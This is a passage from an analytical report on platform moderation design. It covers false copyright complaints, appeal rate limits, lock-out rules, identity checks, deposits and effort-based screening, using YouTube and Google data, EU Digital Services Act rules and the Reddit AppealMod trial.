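The complainant can use an agent's contact details, but the victim has to give her own name, address and phone number, and the complainant gets a copy. That isn't safe for a dissident who posts under a pseudonym or someone hiding from a violent ex-partner. Others may fear a lawsuit or hesitate to make a sworn statement about a law they don't understand.

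Many people who do reply to a complaint have their reply rejected. In the second half of 2023, YouTube forwarded only 21% of counter-notices to the complainant. It rejected 76% because they left out required details or didn't explain why the uploader had the right to use the material. Some of those uploaders had no such right, but others may just have filled in the form badly.

Use of the counter-notice varies widely. The internet services company Cloudflare acted on 54,357 copyright reports in the first half of 2025 and received four counter-notices or appeals, according to its transparency report. YouTube uploaders contested 9.9% of the removals requested through its public form in 2025. Many of the removals were correct, so neither figure measures how many victims stayed silent out of fear.

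Counter-notices can also be abused. Goldman's *It Takes a Lot for 512(f) Claims to Survive a Motion* (2026) describes a case in which a YouTuber accuses others of sending false counter-notices to get their videos restored, knowing that few people can afford to sue. The court let the claim go ahead. After a counter-notice, an honest complainant has to file a lawsuit within about two weeks or the copied video returns, and YouTube says that fewer than 1% of counter-notices lead to a lawsuit. The law's deadlines therefore favour a false complainant until the target sends a counter-notice, and then favour an uploader who copied the video.

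### Two lawsuits against false complainants

In 2019 YouTube sued Christopher Brady of Nebraska, who had filed false copyright claims against other people's videos and demanded money to withdraw them. YouTube counts a copyright removal as a strike and can close a channel that has three unresolved strikes. After two of his targets posted evidence of the extortion, YouTube removed their strikes and closed his account. But Tubefilter (2019) reports that he continued for months under new names and YouTube traced at least 15 identities to him.

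TorrentFreak's *YouTube Settles Lawsuit With Alleged DMCA Extortion Scammer for $25,000* reports that Brady settled for $25,000 and a public apology. According to EFF (2019), he admitted sending dozens of false notices, and YouTube said it would give the money to a nonprofit. *YouTube sues alleged scammer over DMCA extortion scheme* reports that the lawsuit also covered an apparent case of swatting, a hoax emergency call that sends armed police to someone's home. The caller needs the victim's address, which appears in any counter-notice the victim files.

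Google brought a larger case against two men in Vietnam, whom it accused of opening at least 65 accounts and sending false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses to get rid of competing T-shirt sellers (Techdirt, *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims*, 2024). The defendants didn't answer the suit, so the court granted Google a default judgment and ordered them to stop (*Google LLC v. Nguyen et al*, 2024). Such an order may be hard to enforce against people abroad who use invented names.

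A large company paid for both lawsuits. Few T-shirt sellers could have traced 65 accounts to two people in another country.

### Abuse rates by filing tool at YouTube

YouTube's latest copyright report covers 2025. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, reviewers judged that over 6% of removal requests sent through the public form were probably false claims of ownership. This was more than ten times the rate across the other removal tools. YouTube's figures for the second half of 2023 give a finer breakdown:

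| Removal tool | Access | Probably false ownership claims | Removals contested by counter-notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public form | Anyone | 6.17% | 7.5% |
| Copyright Match Tool | Limited | 0.96% | 1.8% |
| Enterprise form | Limited | 0.00% | 1.5% |

The figures cover only attempts that YouTube caught and refused. If a false claim fooled the reviewers, YouTube counted it as an ordinary removal, so the figures don't show how many attacks succeeded.

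Content ID compares uploads with reference files from approved rightsholders and usually makes claims automatically. Rightsholders can block a claimed video, but they mostly take its advertising income instead. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of the 2.5 billion claims made in 2025, or 0.51%, and won 67% of those disputes. They also won 75% of the appeals they filed after losing a dispute.

An uploader's win in a dispute doesn't prove that the claim was false, let alone malicious. The claimant decides the dispute, and the uploader also wins if the claimant doesn't answer within 30 days. Many bad claims are mistakes. For example, YouTube describes a news channel that uploaded public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover as a reference file and ended up making claims against others who used the footage, including NASA.

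### Judging evidence instead of counting complaints

Ten complaints are stronger evidence than one only if the people who sent them judged the post independently. Suppose 1% of a platform's posts break its rules, and an honest user is ten times as likely to complain about a bad post as a good one. One complaint raises the chance that the post is bad to 9%, two independent complaints raise it to 50%, and three raise it to 91%. If one person sends all three from different accounts, they count as a single complaint and the chance stays at 9%.

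The number and age of the accounts reporting a post don't show that the reports are independent. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, that someone was probably keeping to use once they had aged. Checking that accounts belonged to real people wouldn't have been enough in Vietnam either, because many of the accounts there did belong to real people. A reviewer should read the post once and treat a burst of reports as a reason to read it sooner.

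Safeguards against malicious complaints do little harm to people who report in good faith if one complaint is enough to get a review. If the operator waits for several independent complaints, it fails people who receive threats in private messages, since the recipient is the only witness. When a stalking victim asks friends to report the stalker, their complaints may also look like a coordinated campaign.

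### Weighting reporters by past accuracy

Nguyen Van Dai asked Facebook to keep an eye on accounts that often report violations. An operator can do this by giving each reporter a weight, for example

weight = (complaints upheld + 1) / (complaints decided + 2)

A newcomer's reports start with a weight of 50%. Suppose a woman reports 200 messages from a man who is stalking her, and reviewers uphold 60. They reject her report of "see you at the school gate" because they see it without the other messages and don't know that he has been following her. Her weight falls to 30%, below that of a troll with a new account. An attacker who correctly reports 50 obvious spam posts reaches 98% and can then use that weight against a rival.

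A reporter's weight should therefore affect only how soon someone reads their complaint. The operator can also treat the stalker's messages as one case and lower a reporter's weight only for clearly baseless complaints.

Under EU law, platforms give priority to reports from approved organisations called trusted flaggers. SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026) describes how reports from one of them, the Lithuanian group Debunk.org, led Meta to take down 26,255 Facebook pages in 2025. This work is useful, but individuals can't become trusted flaggers, and they may wait longer while staff deal with the priority reports.

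### Leaving content up during review

Let *p* be the share of complaints that are true, *H* the daily harm from leaving bad content up, and *L* the daily harm from removing good content. Leaving the content up until someone has reviewed it does less harm if

*p·H* < (1 − *p*)·*L*

Suppose 70% of counterfeit complaints about phone cases are true. A fake listing costs buyers €20 a day, and removing a genuine one costs its seller €200. The expected harm is €14 a day if the listing stays up and €60 if it comes down, so the platform should leave it up. When a complaint says an intimate picture was posted without consent, the platform should hide the picture before reviewing the complaint, even if most such complaints are false, because leaving up a picture that was posted without consent does so much harm.

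Waiting for a review harms honest complainants, because in 70% of the phone-case complaints the fake stays on sale in the meantime. For insults, the platform can reduce this harm by immediately hiding the post from the person who reported it, but that doesn't help if the post reveals her home address.

Platforms can review even copyright notices before acting on them. Automattic, which owns WordPress.com, checks each notice first and may refuse abusive ones, according to its *Intellectual Property* report. But this takes staff time. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) counts 838 unusable reports in half a year from one company, Enforcity, which sent AI-generated notices about material that Automattic didn't host. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 140 hours that staff could otherwise spend on honest notices.

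### Verified identity for powerful tools

A tool that can remove thousands of videos without review needs stricter access limits than a form that a person reads. YouTube gives users the Copyright Match Tool, which searches for copies of their videos, after they make a valid removal request. It reserves Content ID for about 7,600 approved rightsholders. The low abuse rates of the restricted tools support this approach, although established companies would probably also abuse an open form less than other users would.

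Vetting can also fail. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals* reports that US prosecutors indicted two men in 2021 for allegedly taking millions in advertising revenue by posing as rightsholders' representatives.

Eligibility rules for bulk reporting tools can shut out honest people, such as a photographer who finds too few copies of her work to qualify but too many to report by hand. Requiring an identity document for ordinary harassment reports would be worse, because victims may fear that the harasser will see it. An operator that verifies identity should keep the details from the accused wherever the law allows, and leave a basic form open to everyone.

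### A fast path for repeat victims

In Global Voices' *How Vietnam's state trolls are undermining free speech and democracy* (2023), the advocacy director of the pro-democracy group Viet Tan said it still relied on Facebook's human rights team to reverse automated decisions that followed mass reporting. This was more than a year after Meta removed the Vietnamese network. A published rule would also help people who lack such contacts. For example, after two wrongful suspensions, the platform could require human review of any further complaint before suspending the account again. If Dai's suspensions were all wrongful and a reviewer had stopped the last three, he would have been offline for two months instead of five.

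An abuser could try to earn this protection by asking friends to file false complaints against him. Even if he got it without this trick, it would delay action on his victims' complaints. The protection should therefore expire after some months and never cover credible threats or intimate images.

People who have to file frequent reports need a quick way to do so. A woman who is being stalked, for example, could have one open case and a reviewer who knows its history, so that she doesn't have to explain the same details with every message.

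## Setting rate limits and suspending people who misuse appeals

Some people who file often are spammers, so an operator can't give every frequent filer a quick route. It can set a rate limit, which caps how many appeals someone may file in a given period. It can also suspend the right to appeal of someone whose earlier appeals were baseless, and stop reading their appeals for a while. Both measures take little work because software does the counting, but they can also keep valid appeals from being heard.

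### What to count

An operator can apply a limit to a case, an account, a person, a device or an organisation.

| Limit on each | How an adversary gets round it | Honest people it can shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Case (one post, payment or advert) | Posts the same thing again | Someone whose only appeal a reviewer misjudged |
| Account | Opens more accounts | A publisher with many wrongful removals |
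| Person | Uses a stolen or borrowed identity | People who can't prove who they are, or don't dare to |
| Device | Resets it or buys another | People who share a library computer |
| Organisation | Registers another company | Shops that appeal through the same agency |

Limiting the number of appeals per case is the mildest restriction, because reaching the limit doesn't affect a person's other appeals. Khoros' *Moderation*, a guide to the company's software for online communities, describes a default of one appeal per message, after which the appeal button disappears. Google Maps and Google Play don't accept repeat appeals either, according to Google's *EU DSA Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), so they don't need to suspend anyone for filing them.

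The drawback is that a reviewer's mistake becomes final, because nobody with a good appeal gets a second attempt.

Advertisers get more attempts. Google's *Fix a disapproved ad or appeal a policy decision* sets a limit of three unsuccessful appeals per ad, after which the advertiser has to contact customer support. But a per-case limit is weak if a small change counts as a new case. Google advises advertisers who have fixed a problem and still lost their appeal to make a minor edit to the ad, which triggers a new review, and a seller of fake pills can get a new review the same way.

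Platforms in the EU should be wary of capping how many different decisions a user may appeal. The DSA lets users contest each decision, so a publisher with 50 wrongful removals may file 50 appeals, and a cap of ten a month would delay most of them. Limiting repeat appeals against the same decision is probably much easier to defend.

### How long a limit lasts

A cap of three appeals per week that resets every Monday lets someone file three on Sunday night and three more a few minutes later. Counting appeals over the previous seven days instead prevents this.

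Limits over short periods stop bursts of appeals. Google asks advertisers to wait at least 24 hours before appealing about the same ad again, and marks any appeals sent sooner as duplicates. It may also stop processing appeals from an advertiser who files too many different ones within 24 hours. That could hurt a shop that loses 500 ads to one faulty update, although Google lets advertisers appeal a whole campaign's ads in one batch. An operator that limits appeals by number should count such a batch as one appeal.

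Longer periods work better for people who keep repeating the same misconduct. Google's Safe Browsing service warns people before they open a dangerous website, and the site's owner can clean it up and request a review. Some owners removed the harmful material, passed the review and then put the material back. Under a policy Google announced in 2016, it classifies such a site as a "repeat offender", and the owner can't request another review for 30 days, during which the warning stays up. Hacked sites are exempt.

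This rule has a better trigger than a count of lost appeals, because removing malware for a review and then restoring it shows intent, while someone who loses three appeals may have been right each time. But a careless owner whose site is hacked twice can look much the same from outside, so the exemption depends on how well Google can tell the two apart. If Google gets it wrong, a small shop could face a month of warnings that it might not survive.

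Waiting periods can also cause people to miss appeal deadlines. Since 21 July 2026, Google has not let advertisers appeal from within their accounts against decisions more than six months old. The DSA requires an appeal period of at least six months. If an operator suspends someone's appeals for the last week of that period, it should extend the deadline by a week. Otherwise, the temporary suspension will permanently prevent an appeal in that case.

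### Locking people out after three refusals

Suppose an operator locks people out after three refusals in a row, and its reviewers wrongly refuse 20% of good appeals and rightly refuse 95% of bad ones. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, an honest person who files three good appeals has a 0.2³ = 0.8% chance of being locked out, compared with 0.95³ = 86% for someone who files three bad ones.

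The rule locks out a small share of honest users, but on a very large platform that can be thousands of people. If a million honest users each file three good appeals and another 50,000 people each file three bad ones, the rule locks out 8,000 of the honest users and about 42,900 of the others. Roughly 16% of everyone locked out is therefore honest.

Assuming that mistakes are independent also understates how many honest people are locked out, because reviewers share a rulebook. Suppose the rulebook handles medical photographs badly, and a tenth of the honest appellants post them. Reviewers refuse 92% of this group's good appeals and 12% of everyone else's. The average refusal rate is still 20%, but the three-refusal rule now locks out about 79,400 honest people, ten times as many as before.

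| Refusals in a row before lock-out | Bad appellants locked out | Honest people locked out per million, independent mistakes | Honest people locked out per million, shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 40,000 | 97,600 |
| 3 | 86% | 8,000 | 79,400 |
| 5 | 77% | 320 | 65,900 |
| 10 | 60% | Almost none | 43,400 |

If mistakes are independent, raising the threshold from three to five prevents 96% of wrongful lock-outs and adds at most two reviews per bad appellant. If mistakes are shared, it prevents only about a sixth of wrongful lock-outs, because people with medical photographs keep losing for the same reason.

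A better safeguard is to have someone from another team read a person's three refused appeals before the lock-out takes effect. In the example with shared mistakes, that means checking about 122,300 people. Even if the team rereads all three appeals in full, this adds only about 12% to the reviewing work. If the team identifies three-quarters of the honest people, about 19,900 honest people remain locked out. But it can identify them only if it is free to question the rulebook as well as how reviewers applied it.

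The more appeals a person files, the more likely they also are to have a run of refusals. Even if reviewers' mistakes are independent, a publisher that files 20 good appeals has an 11% chance of losing three in a row at some point, and one that files 100 has a 47% chance. An operator can avoid this by looking at the share of refusals instead. A rule that locks people out when they have lost at least 18 of their last 20 appeals would catch 92% of those who file 20 bad ones, and practically no honest person if mistakes are independent, but reviewers would have to read 20 bad appeals first.

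Google takes a similar approach to people who report adverts. According to Ernst & Young's *2024 Google Ireland Limited DSA Audit Report* (2024), it allows twice as many unfounded reports before suspending someone who has also sent well-founded ones.

The operator should also distinguish refused appeals from abusive ones. Many appeals fail because a rule is hard to interpret or the evidence is thin, and neither is misuse. Suppose reviewers refuse 20% of good appeals but mark only 2% as baseless, and the operator suspends people only after three baseless appeals in a row. If mistakes are independent, this rule would suspend 8 in a million honest people who file three appeals. If reviewers mark 60% of bad appeals as baseless, it would still suspend 22% of bad appellants at the third attempt. Like the DSA's own suspension rule, it will mostly miss skilled forgers.

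### Warnings and ways to contest a limit

The warning the DSA requires before a suspension is most useful if it lists the appeals that counted against the person, explains what was wrong with them, and gives the date the count resets. Without an explanation, an honest appellant is likely to repeat the same argument and lose again. The German civil-rights group GFF argues in a complaint about YouTube that users often can't tell why the platform suspended an account or removed a post, which leaves them with little to argue against.

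Some operators warn people before they have done anything wrong. On its page *Abusing the privacy process may result in account suspension*, YouTube asks people to accept that they may lose their account if they make a false privacy claim. This may deter a few liars, but it may also deter a woman whose former partner has posted a video of her. She can't be sure that YouTube will agree with her claim, and she may take "false" to mean "unsuccessful". Adding that honest mistakes carry no penalty would help. Losing the right to use the form is also a more proportionate first penalty than losing the account.

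People whose appeals go unread need another way to contest a mistaken suspension. At Google, advertisers who reach the appeal limit for an ad can contact customer support. Google also suspends people for up to six months for repeatedly filing unfounded legal notices, and they can contest the suspension by sending a letter to its legal department. Requiring a letter is effective at slowing down spammers, but it poorly serves someone who is trying to get their home address taken down.

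A reasonable design would allow one electronic request for review per suspension, read within a day or two by a person outside the original team. The reviewer only has to decide whether the earlier appeals were baseless, so the check can be quick. People should still be able to report threats and intimate images while suspended. If a faulty update caused the refusals, the operator should erase them from everyone's count without waiting to be asked.

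An EU user whose appeals a platform won't read can still take the original decision to an independent dispute body.

### Linked accounts and identity checks

When accounts are cheap, a person can get around a per-account cap by using linked accounts, as in the earlier example of the fraudster looking for a transfer limit. Linked accounts also make flooding affordable. Under a cap of three appeals per account, someone who buys 100 accounts at €1 each can file 300 appeals. At ten minutes per appeal, reviewers would spend 50 hours on them.

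The operator can treat linked accounts as one. Shared payment cards, devices and identity documents suggest a link but don't prove it. Suppose 1% of a million accounts belong to rings, and software finds 90% of these but also wrongly links 1% of the rest. It would then link 9,000 ring accounts and 9,900 innocent ones.

Because so many linked accounts are innocent, they should share an allowance of appeals but not a punishment. Google goes further with advertisers and may suspend accounts related to a suspended one, as well as any new accounts the advertiser opens. If it suspends accounts for using the same identity documents as a suspended account, it restores them automatically once that account's appeal succeeds. Otherwise, the advertiser has to appeal separately for each account. An agency that lost forty accounts at once might have to file forty appeals about the same issue, which also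 makes more work for reviewers.

Identity checks make extra accounts harder to use. If each appellant must show a passport, the man with 100 accounts is back to three appeals unless he can get other people's documents. Google requires certain suspended advertisers to verify their identity before they can appeal, and those who fail verification three times may not appeal.

The arithmetic of the three-refusal rule also applies here. If a check wrongly fails 10% of honest people at each attempt, and the failures are independent, only 100 people in 100,000 fail three times. But if 2% have a document that the software can't read, they fail every time, and at least 2,000 people lose their appeals without anyone reviewing their cases. Those most at risk include migrants with unfamiliar documents, people who recently changed their name, and people with no valid document. A person should take over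 after the second failure. In the EU, traders whom Google suspends from its marketplaces for failing verification can also go to an outside dispute body, according to Google's *European Union Digital Services Act Resolution Options*.

Others could pass the check but have good reason not to try. An activist who criticises a government under a pseudonym takes a serious risk by giving a platform a scan of her passport, since the platform might leak it or a court might order the platform to disclose it. A store of passport scans is also valuable to thieves.

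The operator can reduce the privacy risk by deleting the scan and keeping only a code that it computes from the document number with a secret key. The same passport always produces the same code, so the operator can detect a second account with that passport, but a thief who steals only the codes can't recover the numbers. If the operator didn't use a key, the thief could compute the code for every possible passport number and look for matches. An operator that wants to identify people still can, so the activist may still stay away.

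It therefore makes sense to ask for documents only when an appeal could release money or restore a valuable seller account, not for appeals about ordinary posts. A refundable deposit would also make extra accounts expensive without identifying anyone, but it would shut out people who can't pay it.

### What the EU's suspension figures count

Maynard counted 1.65 million suspensions over unfounded appeals for July to December 2025. YouTube, which decided about 7 million appeals in that time, issued 1,516,915 of them. Across all the platforms, there were only 438 suspensions for unfounded notices.

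Google's earlier reports make it doubtful that YouTube stopped 1.5 million people from appealing. For the first half of 2025, Google listed no suspended users at YouTube, explaining that the service does not restrict people's ability to appeal. It listed 114,362 for advertisements on YouTube, but these were appeals that it had suspended or not processed, and one advertiser may have filed many of them. Google's *EU DSA Report* gives an equivalent figure of 106,914 for the second half of 2024. If Google still counted this way, the 1.52 million are mostly unread appeals from advertisers.

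The jump from 114,362 to 1.52 million coincided with a change in the reporting rules. On 1 July 2025, a common template replaced formats that had varied widely between platforms, as the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains. At the same time, YouTube's total appeals, including those about advertisements, rose from 2.2 million to 7 million, and the reversal rate fell from about 40% to 9.6%. The number of reversals fell only from about 867,000 to 673,000, so most of the drop in the rate comes from the larger number of appeals. Google may have started counting appeals that it previously left out, or it may have received many more appeals that had no chance of succeeding. Either way, figures from before and after July 2025 don't form a trend.

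Comparisons between platforms are risky too. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents the reporting template as a way to compare moderation decisions easily. But Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found problems with the first reports in the new format from all eight large social networks they examined. YouTube had put its advertising data in separate files in three sections. For user content, it reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative to enforce its terms, while the EU's public database of moderation decisions contained only 170,000. With gaps that large in the basic counts, a ranking of platforms by suspensions would mean little.

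According to Ernst & Young's audit of YouTube for August 2023 to May 2024, the service defined an unfounded appeal as one that someone submits without fixing the violations behind their account's suspension. For advertisements, three such appeals after a warning led to a one-week suspension of the right to appeal. This rule could penalize advertisers whom YouTube had suspended by mistake, because they had no violation to fix and all their appeals would count as unfounded. Such mistakes are probably not rare. Google reversed its decision in 36% of the YouTube advertising appeals it decided in the first half of 2025, and although some advertisers may have corrected their ads first, others presumably had nothing to correct.

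Software applied the one-week suspension automatically, but the auditors concluded that Google had decided case by case, as the DSA requires. That conclusion is hard to accept unless someone had properly assessed each of the three appeals before the suspension.

Maynard concludes that platforms suspend far more people for junk appeals than for junk reports. The YouTube figure only weakly supports this, but Google's counts of suspended people also support it. In the first half of 2025, Google suspended 40,355 users of Google Shopping over unfounded appeals, but only 67 people across all its services over unfounded legal notices. Google received about ten times as many appeals as notices, which explains only a small part of the six-hundredfold difference.

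The way Google imposes suspensions may explain more. At the time of the audit, software automatically suspended advertisers' appeals on YouTube, while staff had to decide whether to suspend someone who reported adverts. Manual decisions are fairer to people who report in good faith, but they make it easier to keep filing false reports. Platforms may therefore be suspending people most readily for the less harmful kind of misuse, since an unfounded appeal mostly wastes a reviewer's time, while a false report can take down someone else's work.

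## Charging fees, deposits or effort

An operator can require a payment or a time-consuming form with every appeal, which gives people who expect to lose a reason not to file. This discourages baseless appeals from the start, whereas a suspension only stops people after they have filed several. The operator doesn't have to judge who is honest, but the requirement also puts off some people whose appeals are good.

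### Why a fee can separate good appeals from bad ones

Someone who weighs up an appeal purely by its costs and benefits will file if

chance of winning × value of winning > cost of appealing

A fee makes appealing more expensive, and among people with the same amount at stake, it first deters those least likely to win. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1995) analyzes when this is useful. He argues that people who lose a case often know whether the court made a mistake, so if they decide whether to appeal, the higher court can spend its time on the cases most likely to contain errors.

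Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, explains how a fee can discourage weak appeals without discouraging strong ones. Suppose a removal costs every affected user €20. A wronged user has an 80% chance of winning an appeal, so filing is worth €16 to her. A user whose post broke the rules has a 5% chance, so filing is worth €1 to him. If the form takes €0.50 worth of time, both will file. With any fee between €0.50 and €15.50, only the wronged user will. Under the same model, a subsidy is sometimes needed instead. If preparing an appeal cost €25, nobody would file, and the operator would have to pay between €9 and €24 of that cost for only wronged users to appeal.

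This clean separation requires users to know whether the operator has wronged them and to have about the same amount at stake. Shavell deals with both complications elsewhere in the 1995 article. Neither condition holds very well on a platform. A man who has misread a rule may be certain he'll win, while the woman with the surgical scar may assume that Instagram knows its own policy.

*On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) gives another reason to charge: appellants tend to appeal too often because they don't pay the court's costs or the other side's. But a reversal can be worth more to society than to the person who wins it. One user's appeal over a trivial post may reveal a faulty update that removed 100,000 other posts, and a fee that deters that appeal harms everyone whose post was removed. Shavell concludes that fees are desirable in principle but face substantial obstacles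 in practice, partly because the authorities lack the information to set them well.

Shavell proposes letting appellants choose between a full appeal and a cheaper preliminary review, in which the court decides whether a full appeal is worthwhile. In his example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000. The preliminary review shows that the chance of reversal is either 10% or 90%. On these figures, appellants whose initial chance of reversal is below about 23% should give up, those above about 69% should go straight to a full appeal, and those in between should ask for the preliminary review. He found no legal system that offers both options.

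### Effort as a substitute for money

In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) study the same problem in welfare programmes, where governments want to help the needy without attracting impostors. They use "ordeal" to mean a burden that people must bear to qualify, such as a tedious application. If one person would get 100 units of benefit from a payment and another only 10, an ordeal with a burden of 11 units keeps the second person away and leaves the first with a net benefit of 89.

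Requiring effort screens out impostors only if the people a programme is meant for gain much more from it than impostors do, or find the effort much easier. Neither is guaranteed for appeals, since a fraudster may gain more from a reversal than an honest user does. Requiring effort also wastes more than charging a fee. The operator can spend a €5 fee on reviewers, but nobody benefits from the 20 minutes an appellant spends on a pointless form.

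*Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* describes a field experiment with a cash-transfer programme in Indonesia. Having to apply can deter rich people more than poor people, but making the application slightly more burdensome deterred both in roughly equal proportions. According to the study's model, waiting times would have to triple, to nine hours or more, to produce a detectable further difference between the two groups. An operator that doubles the length of its appeal form may therefore halve the number of appeals without raising the share of good ones.

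### A five-euro deposit

A deposit that the operator refunds to successful appellants costs honest people less than a fee. With a deposit of €5, someone with chance *p* of winning and *V* euros at stake gains on average

*p·V* − (1 − *p*)·5

| Appellant | Chance of winning | At stake | Average gain | Files? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 70% | €20 | €12.50 | Yes |
| Guilty user | 5% | €20 | −€3.75 | No |
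| Fraudster | 5% | €500 | €20.25 | Yes |
| Honest user with little at stake | 70% | €2 | −€0.10 | No |

The deposit works as intended for the two users with €20 at stake, but it fails to stop the fraudster from appealing and deters an honest person. It deters people with a 5% chance of winning if they have less than €95 at stake, and people with a 70% chance if they have less than €2.14 at stake.

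Raising the deposit doesn't solve this. To deter a fraudster with €500 at stake, the operator would have to ask for more than €26.32, and honest users with less than about €11 at stake would then give up. Whatever the size of a flat deposit, the break-even stake for an appellant with a 5% chance of winning is 44 times that for an appellant with a 70% chance.

The operator could instead ask for a deposit of a quarter of the amount at stake. People with more than a 20% chance of winning could then expect to gain from filing, and people with less could expect to lose, however much was at stake. This suits blocked payments, where the operator knows the amount. But the operator can't assign an amount to a photograph of a scar, and an honest customer with a €500 transfer might not have €125 to spare.

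All this assumes that users know their chances of winning. With €20 at stake and a €5 deposit, an honest user will give up if she thinks her chance is below 20%, even if it is really 70%. A deposit is also harsh on people disadvantaged by the rules. In the earlier medical photograph example, reviewers refused 92% of good appeals. With the same deposit, a user with a good appeal would need more than €57 at stake to make filing worthwhile.

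The Digital Services Act bars online platforms from requiring a deposit for internal appeals. Outside dispute bodies can still ask for one, and so can firms that the Act doesn't cover if no other law forbids it.

### Adversaries who don't need to win

Some adversaries get what they want from an appeal even if they lose. The fraudster who needed ten answers to find a €637 transfer limit would be refused six times and lose €30 in €5 deposits. That is cheap for a number he can use repeatedly. A deposit large enough to deter him would also deter most honest customers.

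An appellant may also find a fee or deposit worth paying if the appeal delays enforcement. If a seller of fake pills earns €200 a day from an advert, and the platform leaves it up during a three-day appeal, he gains €600 by filing a hopeless appeal. Keeping the advert down until the reviewer has decided would remedy this better than a bigger deposit.

Deposits work much better against flooding. At €5 per appeal, the spam ring would have to put down €250,000 to appeal the bans on all 50,000 accounts, and would lose most of it. If a new account costs €1, buying replacements would be cheaper. Each lost deposit would also cover a ten-minute review by someone who costs €30 an hour. Some adversaries will pay with stolen cards, though, and the operator may then face chargebacks.

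### The AppealMod trial on Reddit

Volunteers moderate the communities on the discussion site Reddit. In 2022, *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) tested an effort-based screen for ban appeals in r/pics, a picture-sharing community with over 29 million members. Banned users could normally appeal with a one-line message, while moderators had to look through the user's history, ask questions and sometimes put up with abuse.

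The researchers built a bot that replied to an appeal with a link to a form. Users had to copy out the reason for their ban, explain what they had done and why, say how they would behave in future, and describe the rule in their own words. They also had to pick out acceptable comments from a list of five. The bot hid the appeal from moderators until the user had finished, but a moderator still made every decision.

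Over four months, 880 users appealed. The researchers randomly assigned 438 to the usual process and 442 to the form.

| | Usual process | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Appellants | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Toxic appeals that moderators saw | 58 | 5 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |

The form cut the number of appeals that moderators saw by 70%. It also kept most abuse away from them, because 52 of the 57 toxic appeals in that group came from people who never finished it. People who finished were more likely to get an answer (80% compared with 60%). The median time from clicking the link to completing the form was 4 minutes and 50 seconds.

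Some evidence suggests that the form deterred users with weak appeals more than those with strong ones. Atreja and colleagues trained a simple model on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict from a user's first message whether moderators would grant the appeal. Among users sent to the form, those whose predicted chance was ten percentage points higher had 40% higher odds of finishing it. But the model predicts moderators' decisions, which may not match whether the ban was a mistake.

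The trial was too small to show that the form did no harm. Moderators granted 11.0% of appeals under the usual process and 9.5% with the form, a difference of −1.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, runs from about −5.5 to +2.5 points. At the low end of that range, the form would have eliminated half of the successful appeals. Calculating the interval from the ratio of the two rates instead gives a worst case of about 40%, which is still serious. Atreja and colleagues describe the numbers granted as roughly the same and found no statistically significant difference, but that doesn't show that the form had no effect. They would have needed about 6,000 people in each group to rule out a loss of even a tenth of successful appeals.

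Two effects may also have cancelled out in the total number of appeals granted. The form gave moderators more information, which may have helped some users win appeals they would otherwise have lost, but it may also have led others with equally good appeals to give up.

Atreja and colleagues also go too far when they conclude that the users who gave up were either insincere or toxic. By their own measure, 259 of the 311 abandoned appeals were not toxic, and nobody checked whether these users were sincere. They acknowledge elsewhere that they can't tell why non-toxic users gave up, and that people whose first language isn't English may have found the form harder.

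The form's questions suit guilty users who regret what they did better than users banned by mistake, who have no behaviour to explain or change. Moderators said they were more likely to grant appeals from people who apologised, so a wrongly banned user who insisted on his innocence might do worse than a guilty one who apologised well. A better form would let users answer "I did not break this rule" and ask them to explain why.

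In a three-week pilot, the original message gave no reason for the ban in 4 of 88 cases, and 11 of the 34 people who finished the form wrote that they didn't know why moderators had banned them. The researchers then exempted users who had received no reason and required everyone else to copy the reason into the form.

### AI and the price of five minutes

AppealMod used open-ended questions on the assumption that regret would be harder to fake in writing than by ticking a box. That was reasonable in the summer of 2022, but a language model can now write a contrite paragraph and pick out acceptable comments in seconds. One moderator had asked appellants to write at least 200 words as a sign of good faith, but length is now weak evidence of it.

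If people value their time at €15 an hour, the form took about €1.20 worth of their time. Someone with a 5% chance of winning would fill it in only if more than €24 was at stake. With an AI tool, he might need one minute, worth 25 cents, and would file for anything above €5. A program that fills in the form for thousands of accounts might do it for 5 cents each, so filing would be worthwhile for anything above €1. An honest user with a 70% chance who still writes her own answers needs more than €1.73 at stake. The form now burdens her more than the spammer, which is the opposite of what Nichols and Zeckhauser require.

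AI can also help honest people who struggle with forms. Some people who appeal to vent or insult a moderator may still leave when a bot replies with a questionnaire, so a form may keep protecting moderators from abuse even after it stops screening out insincere appeals.

This is still mostly a prediction. AppealMod ended before ChatGPT came out, and there seems to have been no comparable trial since. The evidence that AI has made filing easier comes mainly from rising volumes, as in Schmitz and colleagues' study of government services. AI can also make it easier to find out where to complain. Agence Europe's *Complaints to European Ombudsman jump by 54% in 2025* reports that complaints rose from 2,264 to 3,490, partly because AI tools suggest the Ombudsman to people who need help with the EU administration.

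Operators can still ask for things that are easy for an honest person and hard for a liar to provide, such as a reply from a phone number that was on file long before the dispute. They can also ask questions whose answers help the reviewer, but they shouldn't count on a long questionnaire to keep people away.

### Flat fees at the UK's employment tribunals

Employment tribunals decide workers' claims against their employers. Like people considering an appeal, these workers choose whether to contest a decision, though their claims are not appeals in this report's sense. Filing was free until July 2013, when the government introduced fees of £390 for simpler claims and £1,200 for more complex ones, such as unfair dismissal. It wanted users to bear part of the cost, and hoped to encourage early settlements and deter weak claims.

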